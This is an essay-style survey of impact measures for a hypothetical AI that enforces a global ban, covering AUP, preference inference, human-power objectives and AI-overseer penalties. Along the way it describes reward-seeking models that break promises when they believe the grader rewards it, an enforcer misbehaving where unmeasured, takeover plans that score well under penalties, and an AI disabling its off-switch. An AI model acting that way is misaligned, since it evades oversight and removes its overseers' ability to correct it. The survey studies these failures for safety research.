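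A penalty written into the reward works the same way. An enforcer trained on thousands of simulated raids, with points off for impact, might learn to leave hospitals' power lines alone. But it needn't learn to calculate the impact of its acts, or to care about the result in situations unlike any in training. So results about a perfect maximiser of the formula don't carry over directly. The trained enforcer might never look for a subagent that cancels its penalty, but it might flood a valley because no simulation contained a dam. Those results apply in full to a system that calculates the penalty before each act and chooses accordingly, as the full version of AUP did in the grid worlds.

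The writer Gwern disagreed with Turner, arguing that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on a discussion forum. Turner partly changed position in 2025, having failed to appreciate in 2022 that language models have already learned what reward is before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it. Turner still predicted that training wouldn't spontaneously produce a system that pursues the reward signal for its own sake. As evidence, Turner cited an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, towards rewriting its own reward function, which Claude did in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

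Newer evidence shows that models can learn something close to this. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained some copies of each version on invented documents in which the grader (the automated process that scores a model's answers) rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained other copies on documents in which the reverse was true. The researchers then gave the copies a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

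A version of the model from late in training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. More training made the model's behaviour depend more on what it had learned about the grader.

Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model can behave well throughout training and then misbehave where nobody is grading it, or where the grader is easy to fool. An enforcer of this kind would keep its side effects small wherever it believed something was measuring them. It would also run most of the world's sensors, so it would usually know when nothing was measuring them.

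## How much the enforcer must know about human values

Turner originally gave two reasons for keeping human values out of an impact measure. Designers want such a measure in case their attempt to teach an AI human values fails, and if the measure relies on the same teaching, one mistake ruins both. A measure that could reliably tell good changes from bad would also make the penalty pointless, because designers could reward the AI for the good changes instead. Krakovna thought this requirement mattered less, and that a measure may draw on what people want as long as it needs less information than teaching an AI human values in general would.

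### The bucket of water

Stuart Armstrong's *Reversible changes* (2019) gives the best-known argument that a measure needs at least some of this information. A robot has to cross a shallow pool, and the fastest route involves kicking a bucket of water into it. The water in the bucket has a slightly different mix of salts from the pool. If people only want a bucketful of water, the robot can undo the kick by refilling the bucket. If somebody balanced the salts for an industrial process, undoing the kick is difficult and takes a lot of work. If the water is from the last bath somebody's husband took before he died, nothing can undo it. The bucket and the pool could be physically identical in all three cases.

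Turner replied that AUP doesn't try to infer what counts as a small impact on people. A reasonably farsighted AUP agent would walk round the bucket, because kicking it would change what the agent could attain for most goals. Armstrong answered that walking round isn't always possible. Almost every action destroys something that matters for some possible goal, so an agent that avoided all such actions would do nothing. Sometimes the agent has to kick the bucket, and only human preferences determine when. An enforcer would often face this problem. When it breaks into a warehouse to seize smuggled chips, it may damage crates that hold either scrap or a family's only photographs.

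Michael Cohen, another commenter, thought AUP might get much of this right without knowing any preferences. For most goals the exact atoms don't matter, so losing the water lowers the agent's prospects about as much as having to mix it again would. The penalty would therefore be larger for a mixture that is harder to remake. Cohen wasn't sure that AUP behaves like this. If it does, it would help with a good deal of enforcement, since a hospital is harder to rebuild than a car wash. But the husband's bathwater is easy to imitate, and the measure would value a hospital's patients according to how hard they are for the enforcer to replace.

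Donald Hobson proposed counting a difference only if it predictably leads to a large difference later, for instance in the amount of energy involved. A robot with this rule would leave the bucket alone if the wrong salts would make a nuclear reactor explode, but it still wouldn't protect the bathwater. The rule would also make an enforcer more careful with an aluminium smelter than with a hospital, which uses far less power.

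Krakovna thought the details about molecules distracted from Armstrong's main point, which was that a value-agnostic measure can't distinguish a bucket that someone values from one that nobody wants, so it may give both the same penalty. Turner called this a cogent summary but saw a deeper disagreement about what impact measures need to do. Krakovna then suggested two ways to supply the missing information. A designer can set the penalty weight according to how much the task matters compared with the bucket, lowering it if the robot has to put out a fire across the pool. Weights on particular states or goals can reflect how much the bucket matters in itself, and an agent might be able to infer these weights from the state of the world.

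Armstrong agreed with both suggestions. He concluded that low-impact AI needs some human preferences but not all of them, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact. This seems right about the hospital, which a pacifist and a general would both want to keep open. People would find it harder to agree on what counts as low impact for a worldwide enforcer, because they differ on whether closing a casino or a coal mine does any damage.

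Hubinger (2019), in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, was sceptical of such a compromise because an impact measure added to make a training objective safe has to capture basically everything the designers might care about, and then it is unclear what the measure adds. This objection has less force against a rule enforcer than against a general assistant, because the enforcer has to decide what to leave alone, not what people should have. But it must still compare losses when it can't avoid them all, for example when it can stop a breach only by cutting off either a hospital or a water plant.

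### What enforcement has to give up

Rohin Shah's objection is broader, since it applies to any measure meant to be objective (independent of human values), safe and useful at once. An objective and safe measure is easy to construct. Suppose no plan can earn a reward above 1, and the penalty for doing anything at all is 2. This penalty contains no human values, and the agent never causes a catastrophe because it never acts. According to Shah, the penalty also has nearly all the properties Turner wanted in an impact measure.

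To show why usefulness is hard to add, Shah imagines people who care intensely about being better than machines at games. For them, AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, would have been a catastrophe. A measure that ignores human values has to treat AlphaGo the same way in their world as in ours, so it either forbids a harmless program in our world or allows a catastrophe in theirs.

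Shah said he hadn't proved the claim. Turner warned against believing it too firmly, since similar beliefs had already held up work on impact measures. Turner also thought AUP would pick up some human values indirectly. If people might switch off an agent whose behaviour they dislike, behaving that way lowers what the agent can attain. Shah replied that the more AUP relies on this, the less objective it is. This indirect route would also work poorly for an enforcer. If anyone could switch the enforcer off, smugglers would do so, and if only a few officials could, it would learn only what those officials dislike.

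An enforcer needs objectivity less than it needs the other two properties, usefulness and safety. It has to be useful, or the rule goes unenforced, and it has to be safe because it is more powerful than anyone who might correct it.

Turner suggested a different trade-off, with low confidence, in which a designer may be able to have only two of three things: large effects, no need to give the AI a description of the world, and few assumptions about values. He saw AUP as a way to get small good effects without a description of the world or many assumptions about values. He also thought an agent with a description of the world might have large good effects and avoid catastrophe without knowing much about preferences. Enforcement needs large effects, so the designer would have to supply either the description or the values. Under Shah's argument, the description alone wouldn't be enough.

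### Choosing the features

The lab-and-hospital case can test this if the measure counts feature values instead of whole outcomes. The three features (the device, the lab and the hospital) have two values each, making six in all. If the enforcer does nothing, it can still bring about five of them: the device finished, the lab on or off, and the hospital on or off. Cutting the lab's line loses two of these, the finished device and the running lab, and scores 2/6, or 0.33. Cutting the district's line also loses the running hospital and scores 3/6, or 0.5.

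This measure penalizes closing the hospital, even though nobody told the enforcer what hospitals are for. (If the device would destroy both buildings, both cuts score 1/6, because the baseline contains no running hospital to lose.) But the result depends on which features the designer lists. Suppose the designer also lists twenty lamps in the lab, each on or off. Cutting the lab's line now loses 22 of 46 feature values and scores 0.48, while cutting the district's line loses 23 and scores 0.5, because the measure gives the hospital no more weight than a single lamp.

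This affects what the enforcer does. With three features and the earlier chances of success (0.98 for the lab's line and 0.995 for the district's), the enforcer cuts only the lab's line at any penalty weight between 0.09 and 2.94 times its reward. With the twenty lamps, that range shrinks to between 0.69 and 2.05. With 64 or more lamps, no weight makes the enforcer cut only the lab's line. A designer who lists the lab's contents in detail and the hospital as one item has made a judgement about values, perhaps without noticing.

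Lindner and colleagues point out that current deviation measures still need some notion of value. The size of a change doesn't show whether it is harmful, neutral or welcome.

The simplest remedy is to weight the features. If a running hospital has a weight of 20 and every other feature value a weight of 1, cutting the lab's line scores 22/65, or 0.34, and cutting the district's line scores 42/65, or 0.65. The designer needs only 46 weights, whereas giving every combination of features its own weight would take more than eight million. People could supply the weights, or the agent could ask for them. Lindner and colleagues mention a method in which an agent asks a human overseer the most informative questions to learn which features it may change.

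A weighted list for one district takes far less information than a model of human values. A list for the whole world would be much longer, although general entries such as homes, hospitals and water supplies would cover a lot. But anything missing from the list has a weight of zero, and a superintelligence could affect many things that nobody thought to list.

### Reading preferences from the state of the world

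Krakovna's suggestion that an agent could infer the weights refers to a method from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019). People have already arranged the world to suit themselves, so its present state contains evidence of what they want. If a fragile vase has stood intact in a room for years, the people who use the room have probably taken care not to break it.

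The method imagines a person, Alice, who has been acting in the room for some time before the robot arrives. She usually, but not always, chooses actions that serve her preferences. The robot sees only the state s₀ in which it starts. For each possible set of preferences θ, it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts τ that could have led to that state:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau, s_0 \mid \theta)$$

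The robot picks the preference parameters θ that make the present state most likely, then combines these inferred preferences with the reward for its task. Shah and colleagues compared it with a robot that penalizes any change in the room's features and another that uses relative reachability.

| Situation | Penalty on any change | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vase stands on the shortest route | Pass | Pass | Pass |
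| A toy train moves by itself and breaks if stepped on | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Alice has been picking apples, and the robot has no instructions | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| A train needs a new battery, which the task doesn't mention | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| A vase stands where Alice never had reason to go | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The robot that penalizes any change immediately breaks the train to keep it in place. The two impact penalties fail the battery test because they treat using up a battery as a side effect. The robot with inferred preferences infers from the one missing battery and the running train that Alice wants the train to run. It breaks the last vase because Alice's route never went near it, so the intact vase gives no evidence of her preferences. When the researchers made the robot uncertain about where Alice had started, it considered more possible pasts and avoided this vase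 too.

An enforcer could learn a great deal this way. A hospital's backup generators and night shift are strong evidence that people badly want it to stay open. But Shah and colleagues point out that people also depend on things they never arranged. The air contains oxygen in spite of what people do, so the method wouldn't infer that they want it. The researchers think this matters little for household robots but may be important for more capable systems. A planet-wide enforcer is an extreme case, because it could damage many things that no person has ever been able to damage.

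The present state also contains the forbidden lab. Somebody paid for it and staffed it, so the enforcer would infer that people want the device. Shah and colleagues expect conflicts of this kind, because inferred preferences usually favour the status quo and a task usually requires a change. Their robot adds the inferred reward to the task reward. They suggest separating the tasks Alice was doing from the conditions she wanted to preserve, or having the robot ask her when the two rewards conflict. The enforcer would also have to infer the preferences of billions of people instead of one, and the state of the world reflects the wishes of powerful people more than those of others.

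The first version needed hand-chosen features and a complete model of how the room works. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned models, and its method could reproduce a simulated robot's skill from a single state. This is progress towards realistic settings, but reproducing a skill does not show that the method can avoid damage.

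The method needs almost no input from people, but it needs a good model of how they behave. It also learns about more than side effects. The robot picked apples without instructions, but an enforcer meant to leave people alone shouldn't take on tasks it thinks they would like done. If the method worked for the whole world, it would produce something close to a full model of human values, and Turner's worry about relying on one would apply.

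### Counting the residents' options

Weighting the features doesn't help with the takeover. An enforcer that controls every switch in the district can still produce any feature value, so it loses nothing and scores 0 whatever the weights are.

The result changes if AUP measures what the residents can do instead of what the enforcer can do. This version treats the residents as one group and gives them random goals, as before. If the enforcer does nothing, they can bring about four outcomes, because the device exists and they run the lab and the hospital as they like. Cutting the lab's line leaves them two outcomes, and cutting the district's line leaves one. A takeover also leaves one, whichever outcome the enforcer chooses.

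| AUP applied to | Cut the lab's line | Cut the district's line | Take remote control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enforcer's options | 0.248 | 0.367 | 0.089 |
| The residents' options | 0.248 | 0.367 | 0.367 |

The narrow cut now has the lowest penalty, which it didn't have under any of the measures scored earlier. The enforcer still doesn't need to know what the residents want, only who they are, what each of them can do, and how its own behaviour affects that. This is a lot to know about people, but it is mostly factual, and a superintelligence could probably learn it.

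However, the enforcer could take control and then switch the buildings on and off whenever the residents asked. The residents would again have four outcomes, all without the device, and the score would fall to 2 · 8/9 − 4/5 − 4/5, or 0.178. The enforcer would therefore prefer this takeover to cutting the lab's line. The residents would have more choices than after the cut, but only while the enforcer continued to obey them.

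Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues offer several ways of counting other people's prospects. One version counts only the possible set of values under which the final state is worst. This is meant to prevent rare disasters, but if one possible person wants only the banned device, the enforcer would be judged by that person's loss each time it succeeded. Another version rewards the agent for finishing in a state where other people can still use the skills on a list. This fits enforcement better, since the designer can leave out any skill that the rule forbids. If the list includes running the lab and running the hospital, cutting the lab's line removes one skill, while cutting the district's line removes both.

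Most of these versions assume that other people act only after the agent has finished, but an enforcer never finishes. The version for an agent that acts at the same time as other people assumes that they follow a fixed policy, which is a poor assumption about people living under a police power. That version also requires probabilities for what each person finds rewarding, so it comes closer to requiring a model of human values, although rough probabilities might be enough.

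### A measure of human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, go further and make people's options the AI's whole objective. The AI forms no beliefs about what anyone actually wants. For each person h and each possible goal g, it estimates C, the person's chance of attaining that goal. In the version from Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, C also shrinks with delay. The person's power, in bits, is

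$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g C_{h,g}^{\,\zeta}$$

A person who can choose between k goals and be certain of attaining the chosen one has log₂ k bits. Heitzig and Potham favour setting the exponent ζ to 2, which makes reliable choices count for more. A choice between two certain outcomes then gives 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses that lead to four different outcomes gives 0 bits, because each outcome can be attained with probability 1/2 and log₂(4 × (1/2)²) = log₂ 1 = 0.

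They tested the 2025 version in a small grid world where a locked door separates a person from part of the room. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

If the residents again count as one person, they have 2 bits if the enforcer does nothing, 1 bit if it cuts the lab's line, and 0 bits if it cuts the district's line or takes control and ignores them. An AI whose only objective is human power would therefore let the lab finish the device, because that leaves the residents with more choices. A rule enforcer would need a separate reward for stopping the breach. Of the two cuts, which both stop it, cutting the lab's line scores higher on human power than cutting the district's. This remains true even if the device would destroy both buildings, because the measure compares the acts with each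 other and needs no baseline. But if the enforcer takes control and does what the residents ask, they have 2 bits, so this kind of takeover again scores highest among the acts that stop the breach.

Heitzig and Potham suggest discouraging dependence on the AI by making it assume that it may at some point start to act at random or even to minimize people's power. Under their formula, with its parameters set to 1, the obliging takeover scores lower than the narrow cut once the assumed chance that the enforcer has turned hostile exceeds one in three. If the assumed chance of turning hostile is one in a thousand each day, the cumulative chance reaches one in three after a little over 400 days, so this approach could work for a long ban.

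The 2026 paper combines the power of different people with the formula

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

The parameter ξ controls how strongly the measure protects the people with the least power. If one person loses their last choice between two options, no gain to k other people who each have one such choice can make up for the loss, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ at 1, this protects the person against the interests of one other person. Protecting them against eight billion others would require a ξ of about 33.

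The choice of ξ would decide how the enforcer treats a smuggler. Suppose everybody has 10 bits, and the enforcer can lock the smuggler up, leaving the smuggler with no choices. If ξ is 1, the enforcer can justify this by preventing about a thousand other people from losing one bit each. If ξ is 33, it can justify the imprisonment only by preventing losses almost as severe as the smuggler's. People with different views on punishment would choose different values of ξ, and the mathematics doesn't determine which is right.

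The measure also needs a set of possible goals, a model of how people with each goal behave, and a decision about who counts as human. Heitzig and Potham leave that decision open. They hope to derive the possible goals from language models, which they say already understand social norms. These requirements demand much less knowledge than a model of what everybody wants, but the enforcer could still give a hospital too little weight if few goals in the set involved one.

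Another problem is that the AI may disable its off-switch. In most of the cases that Heitzig and Potham analysed, it disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It usually leaves a pause button working, unless people would lose too much power during the pause. An enforcer that is holding back a world-ending device would have good reason to expect such a loss. Heitzig and Potham also consider using human power as a constraint, for example by forbidding the AI to let it fall. This seems closer to what a rule enforcer is for, but they warn that such a constraint may be impossible to satisfy. Enforcing a ban on the device could violate the constraint the first time the AI seized one, because losing the ability to build the device counts as a loss of power.

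### Leaving the judgement to overseers

The enforcer could also know very little about human values and rely on humans to judge its actions. Nayebi ranks five goals from highest to lowest priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding impact as measured by AUP, and doing the task. The first three can be defined without knowing much about what people want. The human who approves or refuses each action supplies that knowledge.

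Nayebi proves that an agent can obey people in this way and still do more harm than good. The proof guarantees a benefit on average only under two further assumptions. First, the overseer must switch the agent off whenever the overseer judges that acting would be worse than stopping. An overseer who doesn't know that the district's power line also supplies the hospital would wrongly approve cutting the line. Second, switching the agent off immediately must do no harm on average, which is false for an enforcer that is hours away from preventing a catastrophe.

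Overman and Bayati replace the human with a panel of AI overseers. The penalty for an action is the total difference between their scores for it and for a cautious default, and the penalty weight changes after each step:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here ℓ is the observed harm, from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.1, one fully harmful action raises the weight by 0.095 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless actions cancel a fully harmful one.

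They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which people have labelled 13 kinds of ethical violation, such as stealing and betrayal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored its options for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The system counted a violation only if the player could have chosen an action with fewer violations, which makes sense for an enforcer that sometimes has no harmless option. In one game, the violation rate fell from 21.5 per cent without oversight to 12.7 per cent with a target of 15 per cent, and the player earned about the same reward (55.5 points compared with 54.0). A target of 5 per cent lowered the rate to 6.2 per cent but reduced the reward to 39.5 points.

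This method uses more knowledge of human values than a list of features or a measure of power does. The overseers are language models that have learned about ethics from human writing, so the designer doesn't have to write that knowledge down. The models can supply part of what Muehlhauser and Salamon thought a safe Nanny would need. But the designer still has to trust them to apply their knowledge to plans more complicated than the choices in a game.

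The guarantee also covers only the long-run rate of harm. At a target of 5 per cent, 5,000 interventions could include 250 fully harmful ones, and one of them could be a takeover. Overman and Bayati say their method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and it can learn from a harmful act only if somebody notices the harm. The penalty depends on the overseers seeing the danger in advance. If the enforcer proposes a change to the software of a power grid and all five overseers score it the same as the default, the penalty is zero, however heavily it is weighted.
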